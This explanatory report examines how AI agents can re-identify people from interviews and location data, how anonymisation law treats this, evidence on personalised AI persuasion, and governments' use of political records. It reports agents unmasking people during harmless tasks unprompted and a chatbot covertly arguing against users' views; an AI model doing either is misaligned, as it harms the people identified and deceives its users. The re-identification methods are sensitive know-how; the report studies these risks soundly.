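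Better redaction makes people harder to identify. Li and colleagues tried standard software that removes names, places and similar details on 53 real interviews they had judged re-identifiable. Between 26 and 40 people remained identifiable, depending on which model was used to identify them. When a language model instead found and rewrote revealing details, between zero and seven people remained identifiable. This method kept 72 to 76% of the information that the team thought researchers would want.

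Agents can also identify people from data that contain no words. Researchers showed in 2013 that four times and places were enough to single out 95% of people in a phone dataset of 1.5 million, but attaching names to such records was slow work. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) tested agents on three weeks of simulated phone locations, built around the real homes and workplaces of 43 volunteers in Switzerland. The researchers searched the web themselves and found that 25 of the volunteers could be identified from public sources. The agents correctly named 18 of those 25 and gave one wrong name. An attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. In 2007, a similar attack on 172 drivers, using a single directory, named about 5%. The Swiss sample is small, and the agents had good public registers to work with, so the rate may not hold elsewhere.

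### Would it work on moral interviews?

Nobody appears to have tried these attacks on interviews about morals or politics. They would probably succeed less often, because the projects scientists describe have public entries with titles and authors, but there is no such index of who thinks an abortion law is cruel. Consistent with this, the success rate across all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people who weren't scientists, was about half of what Lermen and colleagues found among the scientists, although the methods differed.

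On the other hand, people explain their moral views by talking about their lives. The pharmacist's few sentences would identify her to anyone in the valley, and in a longer interview she might mention a divorce, a strike or a brother's illness. Most of this is not on the web, so an agent searching there would find little. But the ICO tells organisations to consider estranged partners and stalkers, as well as journalists and researchers, when judging whether someone could be identified, and an estranged husband would recognise her story without any software.

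Officials also have records that narrow the search. The ministry that licenses pharmacies has a list of owners, presumably with their ages and addresses. It would search 2,000 names instead of 8 billion, and Lermen's table shows how much a smaller pool helps. If 80 candidates were left, the ministry could check each one.

PRISM's records link conversations about divisive subjects to demographic details, which puts them somewhere between a survey and a life story. Some countries presumably contributed only a handful of participants. If a participant also argues about the same subjects online under a traceable name, someone could try to match those posts to the record. The film test suggests that a few shared opinions would rarely be enough to identify a person, but a dozen might be.

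### What counts as anonymous

The EU's data-protection law does not apply to anonymous data, so its scope depends on how "anonymous" is defined. In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the authorities that enforce the law, adopted a new draft definition. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) contain three criteria. The public could comment on the draft until 30 October, according to *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The second criterion appears here as summarised in that commentary.

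| Criterion | Data meet it if |
|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No combination of details in the data belongs to only one person |
| No Linkage | Nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset |
| No Inference | Nobody can use the data to reach a conclusion about a particular person that affects their rights or interests and that general knowledge would not have provided |

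Data that meet all three are anonymous. If they fail one, the holder must investigate further, because they may still be anonymous in practice.

AI agents make little difference to isolation, which depends only on the data. The arithmetic above suggests that almost any long record of a person's values could be isolated with or without AI.

The EDPB suggests that answers to an opinion survey might meet the linkage criterion for anonymity if they include no traceable demographic data. That seems reasonable for multiple-choice answers, but PRISM includes demographics, and people in interviews volunteer their own. The law considers whether someone is reasonably likely to use a given method of identification, given its cost and duration. When an attempt takes minutes and costs a few dollars, a data holder can no longer argue convincingly that it would be too much trouble. The EDPB expects AI agents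 to reduce the time and cost further. It also warns holders against assuming that nobody would want to identify people, and it does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. Terms of use like PRISM's would therefore only supplement technical protection.

The inference criterion has a large exception for conclusions about the population as a whole. Suppose a model predicts the pharmacist's view of the abortion law equally well whether or not it was trained on her record. The prediction is still personal data about her, but it does not make the dataset fail the criterion. Some exception of this kind is necessary, because otherwise no general finding about people could be anonymous. But the exception also means a dataset could meet all three criteria and still help someone profile people who never took part.

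British organisations have to apply the ICO's "motivated intruder" test. They imagine a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data, can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and is willing to ask around. The ICO already lists AI chatbots among this person's resources, in guidance that has been under review since the law changed in June 2025. AI agents give an ordinary intruder some of an experienced investigator's skill, and they make it practical to search a whole dataset instead of pursuing one target. Lermen's agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile. At that price, a million records would cost $1 million to $4 million, which is too much for a stalker but affordable for a government.

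Neither regulator objects to lucky guesses. The ICO wants a degree of certainty that the information is about one person and not another, and the EDPB would excuse a case where an attack gets one person right but the attacker can't tell which one. Agents weaken this defence because some can tell their good guesses from their bad ones. For the six strongest set-ups with web search in Wen and Li's tests, between 18 and 45% of all the names were right. Among the names that the models marked as high-confidence, 89 to 97% were. (The wrong names that remain still belong to real people, who would find themselves credited with a stranger's opinions.)

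People may be identified even when nobody intends it. Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes linked records to individuals during harmless tasks, without being asked. A researcher who wanted only a summary of the pharmacist's interview might also get her name.

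## Does knowing someone's values make them easier to persuade?

A political campaign that had the pharmacist's name beside her views could use them in three ways. It could decide whether she is worth contacting. It could word its message to suit her, perhaps by calling its health policy a matter of compassion and not mentioning the Church. Or, if it expected her to vote for the other side, it could try to discourage her from voting. All three are forms of psychographic targeting, which means choosing or wording messages according to a person's estimated personality or values.

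Experimenters have mostly tested whether tailoring a message's wording to the recipient makes it more persuasive. In the largest experiment, personal information helped only a little. This result is only partly reassuring, because campaigns may find profiles more useful for choosing whom to contact.

### How Cambridge Analytica got its profiles

Cambridge Analytica is the main reason the public worries about psychographic targeting. It was an American voter-profiling company, part of the British SCL group, that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, describes how the company obtained its Facebook data.

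In 2014 the company wanted to predict voters' personalities from their Likes, as researchers at Cambridge University had done. A psychologist at the university, Aleksandr Kogan, had a Facebook app that could collect data about its users and their friends. Facebook had just announced that it would stop this, but it gave existing apps another year. Kogan set up a business, Global Science Research, and reused the app for a new survey. A survey company recruited Americans to take it for a few dollars each.

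About half of them at first refused to share their Facebook profiles. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica then added a promise to the request: "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But the app collected each person's Facebook user ID, which leads to their profile. Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans agreed, and the app also copied data about 50 to 65 million of their friends, most of whom had presumably never heard of it.

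Kogan trained an algorithm on the survey takers' answers and Likes to estimate five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from Likes alone, then applied it to their friends' Likes. He generally wanted at least ten Likes before he trusted a score. The surveys also asked about voting habits, political orientation and controversial issues, so he could score those as well. His company then matched the scores to American voter records by name, date of birth and location.

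The resulting data covered at least 30 million identifiable Americans, more than a hundred for each survey taker. Cambridge Analytica and its British affiliate paid over $500,000 for the work, or roughly two cents per American covered.

### What investigators made of the company's claims

The UK's data-protection regulator examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents to try to reconstruct what the company had done with its data. In its final letter to Parliament, ICO (2020) described mostly ordinary methods. The company's analysts had downloaded free software libraries and tested standard algorithms to see which predicted best. Their models had some success with people in the training data, but the regulator thought that accuracy on anyone else was "likely much lower". Some of the company's staff doubted the predictions and worried about what its leaders were telling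 the public.

The company advertised over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. An incomplete inventory from September 2015 supports that view. Someone who appeared in all the main files would have had about 4,100 data points, and the largest files covered 160 million people. Only ten of those data points were psychographic, and they were available for only 30 million people.

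Other accounts credit the company with more involvement in campaigns than the evidence supports. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* says that it was involved in Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit. The ICO found that Kogan's data on American voters could not have served the Brexit campaign, and that the company did only a little work on a political party's membership data for a separate group, Leave.EU. The ICO suspected that campaigners in the 2016 US election had used some of Kogan's data, but it could not link any of it to a particular part of the campaign.

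The penalties were modest. Facebook paid £500,000. A court fined SCL Elections £18,000 for failing to comply with an enforcement notice, and its director, Alexander Nix, was banned from running a British company for seven years. In the United States, Nix and Kogan settled with the FTC. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*. The FTC found that the company had broken the law and ordered it not to misrepresent how it protects personal information, but the order probably had little effect because the company was bankrupt.

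Facebook demanded in December 2015 that the data be deleted, and both Kogan and SCL certified that they had complied. But in 2019 the FTC alleged that other people or organisations still had the data, or models built from it, and the ICO had found copies in several Gmail accounts.

The case is good evidence that a company can obtain named profiles of tens of millions of people by deceiving a few hundred thousand. Much of the belief that the profiles changed anyone's vote comes from the company's own sales claims, so the case is weak evidence that they did.

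### The voters marked "Deterrence"

In September 2020, Channel 4 News' *Revealed* described a leaked database from Trump's 2016 campaign that held details on almost 200 million Americans. In 16 closely contested states, an algorithm had sorted millions of voters into eight groups so that the campaign could show each group different ads. One group was called "Deterrence". Trump's chief data scientist later said publicly that it contained people the campaign "hope don't show up to vote".

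The group included 3.5 million Black Americans, who were heavily overrepresented relative to their share of the population. The last column below is calculated from the two before it. For Georgia, for example, it is (61 ÷ 32) ÷ (39 ÷ 68).

| State | Black share of population | Black share of "Deterrence" | Chance of being in the group, compared with other residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 32% | 61% | 3.3 times as high |
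| North Carolina | 22% | 46% | 3.0 times as high |
| Wisconsin | 5.4% | 17% | 3.6 times as high |

An algorithm could have produced these figures without using race. In exit polls, 89% of Black voters said they had chosen Hillary Clinton, so any list of firm Clinton supporters would include many Black voters. Leaving race out of the algorithm would not have made the people on the list any better off.

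The campaign called the report "fake news" and did not answer CNN's specific questions about the database. CNN (2020) had not seen the data and could not verify the findings. The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* (2020) reports that an aide who had handled data in 2016 said the material went unused. Unlike the campaign's response, this concedes that the material existed. In 2018, the campaign's digital director, Brad Parscale, had said he was "nearly 100 percent sure" it had not run any campaigns aimed at African Americans.

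Other evidence contradicts him. Channel 4 News saw a confidential document in which Cambridge Analytica said the campaign had aimed a video at African Americans and spent $55,000 on it in Georgia alone. The video showed Clinton's old remark about "super predators", which many people took to be about Black youths. Less than two weeks before the election, a senior campaign official told Bloomberg that "we have three major voter suppression operations under way". CBS News' *Trump campaign talks about its "voter suppression" efforts* names the targets as young women, Black voters and white liberals. The Week's *Trump senior official says campaign is actively trying to 'suppress' voters* quotes Bloomberg's description of a quiet effort to keep Black people who seldom voted away from the polls, particularly in Florida.

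The intention therefore seems well established, and someone inside the campaign has publicly explained the label, but what happened next is much less clear. Facebook had no public library of political ads in 2016, and many of the campaign's ads could vanish once it stopped paying for them, so outsiders can't tell which ads people in the group saw. Black turnout fell that year, the first drop in a presidential election in 20 years, but Clinton was also an unpopular candidate, and a Channel 4 journalist told CNN that the effect of the ads was "impossible to measure".

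It is also unclear whether personality scores had anything to do with the list. Estimates of someone's party and how often they vote would probably be enough to decide whom to discourage from voting, and American campaigns had both long before anyone analysed Facebook Likes.

### Ads that match a personality

The best-known field test of psychographic wording appeared in 2017, after the election. According to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*, Sandra Matz and her colleagues matched Facebook ads to people's estimated extraversion or openness, showed the ads to more than 3.5 million people, and found differences in what they bought. An ad for an outgoing person might show a party, and one for a reserved person a quiet evening at home. The researchers did not claim that the method works on every individual.

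Dean Eckles and other critics objected to the design. Facebook's software shows an ad to the people it predicts are most likely to respond, rather than to a random sample of the advertiser's chosen audience, so each version of an ad may reach different people. A matched ad could therefore do better because it reached more interested customers, even if its wording made no difference. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz's team accepted that this can spoil field studies in general but argued that it was unlikely to explain their own pattern of results, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The experiment also measured only shopping, and people probably change their choice of cosmetics more readily than their political party.

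Later researchers used language models to write the messages. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, and found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to a psychological profile were more influential than untailored ones. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites a study that found small gains from matching political ads to a reader's personality, especially openness. That study measured how persuasive people found the ads, which can differ from whether the ads changed their minds.

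Telling people that they are being targeted doesn't seem to protect them much. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed some participants a pop-up warning beside political ads matched to their personality, but the matched ads kept a persuasive advantage.

### What the 81% figure compares

A conversation gives a persuader more chances to adapt than an ad does. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people each debate either another participant or GPT-4 online for about ten minutes. The researchers assigned the topic and the side, so someone might have to defend school uniforms without caring about them. Some opponents received the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation of the person they were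 debating. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

The study became known for finding an 81% rise in the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent. Here is that result with the others, all measured against a human opponent who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Personal data | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
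| Human | No | (baseline) | |
| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81% therefore mixes the effect of swapping a human for GPT-4 with the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. To separate them, one can divide the odds for GPT-4 with data by the odds for GPT-4 without it:

1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49

The personal data raised the odds by about 49%, but the interval around this estimate runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have made no difference. The original article reported this comparison as statistically significant because of a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (September 2026) changed the P value from 0.04 to 0.07 and wrote that the comparison alone can't establish that personalization gives GPT-4 an additional advantage.

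There are other reasons for caution. Human opponents who had the same six facts were no more persuasive than those who didn't. GPT-4's style also looked much the same with and without the data, although that comparison counted types of words and might miss a well-chosen example.

The preprint's abstract, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), had made the baseline explicit: "with respect to debates with other humans". The published abstract dropped those words, and some later readers have taken the figure for the effect of personalization. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, mention the human baseline in their introduction, but their methods section presents 81.2% as the increase "with personalization". They then used it to decide how many people to recruit. It translates into an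 expected effect of 0.33 standard deviations, whereas 48.7% would give 0.22, and an effect that small takes more than twice as many participants to detect. (In their own experiment, GPT-4's personalized texts on ten political questions moved readers no more than a neutral text did. There was no unpersonalized GPT-4 text to compare them with.)

### The largest test

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with enough participants to detect small effects. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group who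 had no persuasive conversation.

The team tried three ways of using personal information:

- They added the person's initial rating, and the person's written explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations labelled with those ratings and explanations, plus nine demographic and political facts such as age, ideology and party.
- They trained a second model, called a reward model, to pick whichever of several possible replies would best persuade a person with those characteristics.

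Together these methods added 0.43 points to the average shift in opinion, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. None added more than one point in any experiment. When the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could, opinions shifted by about eight points, so personal information made the shift about 5% larger.

Other changes had larger effects. Asking the model to fill its argument with facts and evidence raised the shift by 27%, from 8.34 to 10.60 points. Training models specifically to persuade raised it by as much as 51%. Adding a reward model to a small model that anyone can download raised its shift from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. These methods also made the models' claims less accurate.

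This study is a closer test of a values record than the Salvi experiment, because the models received people's positions and reasons in their own words. Its result agrees with an earlier one by Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, who gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each reader. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports that the tailored messages were on average no more effective than a good general one.

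Hackenburg and colleagues told some models to use moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of values the listener already holds. For example, someone might defend environmental protection to a religious conservative as care for creation. Moral reframing was less persuasive than simply telling models to be persuasive. But the models were given, at most, the person's demographics, politics and comment on the issue. A model given an hour of someone's moral reasoning might choose its frames better.

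Personalization may have more potential than these averages suggest. A persuader who has personal data can always ignore it and send the general message, so in principle the data can't make them less persuasive. The survey concludes that researchers should look for the kind of personalization that works best instead of asking whether it works at all. That is fair, but the models in these experiments had the data, and it made them only slightly more persuasive. The gain may also depend on the issue. In a 2023 experiment by Ben Tappin and others, views on an immigration policy clearly changed only when the researchers chose messages to suit the recipients, while views on basic income changed whether or not they did.

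The newest models that Hackenburg and colleagues used date from spring 2025. Current models draw better inferences about individuals, so the gain could be larger now.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

All these participants knew they were in a debate or discussion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion. They built a chatbot service, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The second group had an ordinary chatbot throughout. The third had the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then one openly persuasive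 conversation about universal basic income.

The hidden arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In an imaginary referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would move the result by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21.

The covert chatbot had little effect partly because it had few chances to discuss basic income. The topic came up in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who received at least one hidden argument moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, far less than after an open conversation. Some participants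 also noticed the attempt to persuade them. Those with the covert chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

This is good news about chatbot companies that might want to steer their users quietly, but it doesn't measure how much a profile helps a chatbot persuade someone. Velez and colleagues varied how openly the chatbot argued, not how much information it had about the person. Both persuasive versions needed to have the person's side of the issue, which the researchers found out by asking. To measure the effect of a profile, they would have needed two groups who received the same kind of argument, one from a chatbot with a record of their values and one from a chatbot without it.

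### What a fuller record might add

A persuader can learn what a person thinks during a conversation. Someone who argues with a chatbot about abortion will soon reveal their objections, and the chatbot can answer those objections whether or not it has a file on the person. That may be why adding the file made so little difference in Hackenburg's experiments. The survey also describes conversations in which GPT-4 addressed people's own conspiracy beliefs, which people can explain as they talk, and reduced those beliefs by about 21%, with effects that lasted two months.

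A stored record would help a campaign more in deciding whom to contact than in the conversation itself. Suppose a campaign can contact 100,000 of a million voters. One voter in ten is open to persuasion, and a standard message persuades 5% of those and none of the rest. Tailoring the message raises that rate by a twentieth, to 5.25%, which is about the improvement Hackenburg and colleagues found.

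| Whom the campaign contacts | Message | Persuadable people reached | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 100,000 | Standard | 10,000 | 500 |
| A random 100,000 | Tailored | 10,000 | 525 |
| A list that is right half the time | Standard | 50,000 | 2,500 |

The mediocre list gains 2,000 votes, compared with 25 for the tailored message. Campaigns evidently reason this way. The New Republic reported in 2016 that Trump's team had identified 13.5 million voters in 16 states whom it considered persuadable.

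But the invented numbers depend on two assumptions, that some people are much easier to persuade than others and that a record can show which. Salvi and colleagues note that researchers dispute the first. If a message moved everyone equally, a list of persuadable people would be useless. Velez's experiment offers a little evidence on each side. The open conversation moved people who had favoured basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and people who had opposed it by 0.22, so a campaign that knew their positions could have predicted who would move further. But people whose earlier chats had suggested more openings for hidden arguments heard more than twice as many of those arguments as the others did, and moved no further.

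None of these experiments used records of people's values to choose whom to approach and then compared the results with approaching people at random, though such a test would not be very difficult. Nearly all of this work measures opinions on a questionnaire minutes after the conversation, so it would also be worth checking whether votes change. In Hackenburg's follow-up a month later, 36 to 42% of the effect remained.

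Researchers have also begun to test persuasion using personal data that surveys don't collect. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave a chatbot the heart rate and pupil size of 24 people in virtual-reality headsets. The participants moved toward the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations when it had these readings, compared with 26% when it didn't. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence. When the chatbot had the readings, it also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the readings may not explain the whole difference.

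Attempts to discourage people from voting remain harder to study. A campaign could try to keep someone at home by making voting seem pointless or both candidates seem equally bad, without changing that person's mind about any policy. Experiments that measure agreement with a policy would miss this even if it worked.

Persuasion experiments would also miss intimidation, where a record of someone's values could matter a great deal. If a licensing ministry let a pharmacist know that it had seen her view of the abortion law, her opinion wouldn't change, but she might stop telling customers where the clinic is. An ethics committee is unlikely to approve an experiment that threatens people with their private views, so the evidence has to come from places where governments have made such threats.

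## What have governments done with records of people's political views?

The best-measured case comes from Venezuela. In 2002 and 2003, more than 4.7 million Venezuelans used their constitutional right to petition for a vote to remove their president, Hugo Chávez. Their signatures ended up in a searchable database. Many of the signers lost jobs or pay, and economists later calculated the losses.

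### How a petition became a blacklist

Venezuela's 1999 constitution let voters recall an elected official halfway through the term if 20% of them signed a petition. *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) describes three attempts to remove Chávez. The first petition, in November 2002, asked for a non-binding vote and gathered almost 1.6 million signatures, but the Supreme Court blocked it. The second gathered 2.8 million in one day in February 2003, but the Electoral Council rejected it because people had signed before the halfway point of the term. The third gathered nearly 3.5 million between 28 November and 1 December 2003 and led to a vote.

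To sign the third petition, voters had to go to one of 2,700 official stations and provide their name, identity number, date of birth and fingerprint. The government had called the earlier signatures fraudulent, and a petition that can remove a president needs protection against forgery. But these precautions also created a verified record of who opposed Chávez. A billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not."

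In *Case of San Miguel Sosa et al. v. Venezuela* (2018), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that in January 2004, before the Electoral Council had validated the signatures, Chávez authorised a member of parliament, Luis Tascón, to collect copies of the forms. Tascón put the names on a website where anybody could type in an identity number and learn whether its owner had signed. Chávez read out the address on his Sunday television programme. The official reason was to expose fraud, and Tascón had said of an earlier list that it would let citizens check whether someone had forged their signatures. Some people probably did use it for that.

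In March the health minister said that "those who have signed are out", then withdrew the remark within days. The foreign minister said that signers in positions of trust should resign and would otherwise be moved to other duties. The communications minister denied that there was any persecution. Meanwhile, Rocío San Miguel, a legal adviser to the National Border Council since 1996, and two of her colleagues received letters ending their contracts without explanation. All three had signed the petition. Fourteen years after they lost their jobs, the Court announced in *Venezuela es responsable por la desviación de poder y la discriminación política* (2018) that it had found the state responsible for misuse of power and political discrimination against them.

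At the state agency that insures bank deposits, 80 employees lost their jobs after a staff list began to circulate. Some of them said the list graded everyone from 1, for a militant Chávez supporter, to 6, for a radical opponent, and noted who had signed. Their director said they were clinging to a culture that did not fit the government's plans. If the employees' account is right, someone used a record of one lawful act to build a profile of each person.

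Chávez told officials to "bury the Tascón list" in April 2005, after letters persuaded him that some offices were still using it to decide who could work. By then, a more detailed program called Maisanta held records on all 12.4 million registered voters. A clerk who typed in someone's identity number could see that person's name, birth date, address, participation in several social programmes, and whether they had signed the third petition. Hsieh and colleagues date the program to spring 2004 and its spread through the public sector to the months after Chávez won the recall vote that August. The Court dates the program to the legislative elections of 2005. Street vendors sold copies on CD, and the Court noted in 2018 that both lists were still on the internet.

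### What a signature cost

Individual stories of dismissal don't show how common the punishment was, and formal complaints are little better. One university's human rights centre recorded only 15 complaints, and a witness from the centre told the Court that those who came were afraid of further reprisals. Hsieh and colleagues avoided this problem by using the blacklist itself.

The researchers had a copy of Maisanta and a national household survey that asked about work and pay but not politics. They matched the two by date of birth, sex and *parroquia*, a district with an average of 25,000 inhabitants. Maisanta did not include sex, so they inferred it from first names. The combination of these three details was unique for 97% of the people in the survey. Some voters shared all three with others, but if everyone in such a group had made the same choices about signing, the researchers knew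 what each of them had done. In effect, they re-identified people in a government survey to measure the harm, and an official with the same two files could have done so for other reasons.

Signers had earned about 9.5% more than non-signers before the petitions, so a simple comparison of pay afterwards would have hidden much of their loss. The researchers compared changes instead:

effect = (signers' pay after − signers' pay before) − (non-signers' pay after − non-signers' pay before)

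The gap between the groups was steady from 1997 to 2004. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by about 5% relative to everyone else's, and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011) put the fall in employment at 1.3 points in the published article. The evidence for the fall in earnings is stronger. Based on the standard errors in the 2009 paper, the 95% interval for the fall in earnings is about 2% to 8%, while the interval for employment is from almost zero to nearly 3 points.

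The losses were concentrated among people Maisanta listed as signers. The table shows how their earnings changed relative to non-signers' earnings, in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes.

| Group | 2003–2004 | 2005–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed only the first or second petition | +3.0 | +1.5 |
| Signed the third petition | −3.0 | −9.3 |

Everyone in this table had publicly opposed Chávez, and all their names had been online at some point. The people who paid for it were the ones an official could look up in a few seconds. That is good evidence that a convenient database did damage that the government's hostility alone had not. (The signers of the third petition had already lost about 3% in 2003 and 2004. This could reflect the dismissals of early 2004, or a decline that began before anybody used the list.)

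Another possible explanation is that people who expected to do badly under Chávez were more likely to sign, and then did badly for reasons unrelated to any list. In the paper's model, *T* is someone's distaste for Chávez, *P* is the punishment for signing and π is the chance that he stays in power. The person signs if *T* > π*P*. The measured change in signers' incomes is then −*P* plus a term that is zero only if distaste for Chávez is unrelated to how a person's income would have changed under him without the punishment.

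Hsieh and colleagues tested this by looking at non-signers who resembled signers. Educated non-signers did not lose ground, as they should have if the economy had become worse for educated professionals in general. Neither did non-signers in industries where many people had signed. The estimate for occupations is too imprecise to show much, but together these checks make punishment the more likely explanation.

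Signers also moved into worse jobs. The share of them working in the public sector fell by 1.7 percentage points, or roughly a tenth, and more of them worked in the informal sector, which usually pays less and offers less security. In a separate survey in 2008, 24% of people who had changed jobs because of a layoff blamed their political opinions. The paper also estimates that the whole economy lost 3.4% of output, but this figure is much more speculative because it assumes that employers lost as much from the bad matches as workers did.

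Maisanta recorded only one political fact about each voter, and it was something the voter had chosen to do in public. A values corpus holds much more. The pharmacist's record, for example, includes a view that she has never acted on and hides at work.

### Informers, registers and flags

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, collected opinions by hand. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and about 189,000 informers in a country of some 16 million, or about one for every 60 inhabitants. Informers reported what colleagues, friends and occasionally spouses said in private. Officers used these details, including jokes, doubts and marital troubles, to wreck a person's career, reputation or friendships without an arrest, a method they called *Zersetzung* (decomposition). The Stasi left 111 kilometres of files, but it could watch people closely only where it had staff or informers to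 do it.

In the Netherlands, officials had built a good record system for ordinary purposes before anyone thought of persecution. Dutch municipalities kept a card for each resident, and the card included religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers inherited the registers along with the civil servants who ran them. In 1941 they ordered Jews to register separately, and about 160,000 people did, including people with only one or two Jewish grandparents. The existing cards made it risky to stay away. The occupiers and their helpers killed about three quarters of the country's Jews, compared with roughly 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Historians disagree about how much of the difference is due to the registers. The type of occupation government, the flat terrain and the conduct of the police probably mattered too. But members of the Dutch resistance thought the records important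 enough to blow up part of Amsterdam's registry in 1943. (The cards recorded religion, not political opinion. They are relevant here because the people who filled them in had no way of knowing who would later read them.)

Police relied heavily on software to choose whom to investigate in Xinjiang, the region in western China that is home to most of the country's Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. Their system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's phone app for officers and found 36 types of people to be investigated. Grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, and collecting money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". The police treated such behavior as a sign of people's beliefs, even though none of it was a statement of belief.

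A leaked police bulletin from the same system, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, covers one week in June 2017. The platform had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and criminally detained another 706, so about two thirds of those flagged were detained in some form within days. China's government describes the programme as a response to terrorism and the camps as vocational schools, but even on that account, officials used a computer-generated list to decide whom to pick up.

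### What a trial has established in the United States

Recent American evidence varies widely in quality, and the best comes from a trial. In 2025 the Trump administration began arresting and trying to deport foreign students and scholars who had taken part in pro-Palestinian protests. The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association sued. The government said it was acting against terrorism and antisemitism. Secretary of State Marco Rubio relied on a 1952 immigration law. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*, the law allows deportation when someone's presence could seriously harm foreign policy.

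Peter Hatch, an intelligence official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), told the court that a "Tiger Team" formed in March 2025, received as many as 5,000 names, and wrote reports on about 200 people who had potentially broken US law, according to First Amendment Watch. He also testified that the names came mainly from Canary Mission, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Landmark Trial Ends With Court's Ruling to Come*, a summary from the plaintiffs' lawyers. Canary Mission is an anonymous private website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hatred of the US, Israel or Jews. JTA's *Deportation filing confirms that Trump officials used Canary Mission list* (2025) also cites sworn testimony that the site became a primary resource for the team.

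The process had few checks. The dossiers discussed people's pro-Palestinian views, and an official named Watson referred cases to the State Department, which could revoke their right to stay. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AAUP v. Rubio Daily Trial Updates* reports that he admitted never declining to refer a case. He sent his letter about Mahmoud Khalil, one of the best-known protesters, the day before Khalil's arrest.

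Judge William Young ruled against the government in September 2025. He found that officials "viewed" Canary Mission "as a primary source" for investigating protesters (quoted in Working Immigrants, *DHS used private sources to identify foreign students*, 2025). In January 2026 he declared the deportation policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also gave members of the two associations a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status, but an appeals court has suspended that part. The Knight First Amendment Institute lists the case as ongoing.

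Officials got the names from a private group that had already compiled a list of people and their opinions for its own purposes. They used the list because it was available, and the government didn't have to survey anybody. For anyone thinking of building a values corpus, the source of the names is the most instructive part of the case.

### Reading visa holders' posts

Whether officials also use AI to find people is much less certain. In March 2025 news organisations reported that the State Department had started an "AI-fueled" programme called Catch and Revoke to review the social media accounts of student visa holders. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* says the government reportedly did this. The policy of reading posts is better documented than the use of AI. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting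 noncitizens* lists a directive of 25 March 2025 for consular officers to review all student visa applicants' social media for links to terrorism. It also lists a $30 million contract in April for the data company Palantir to build a platform called ImmigrationOS for ICE.

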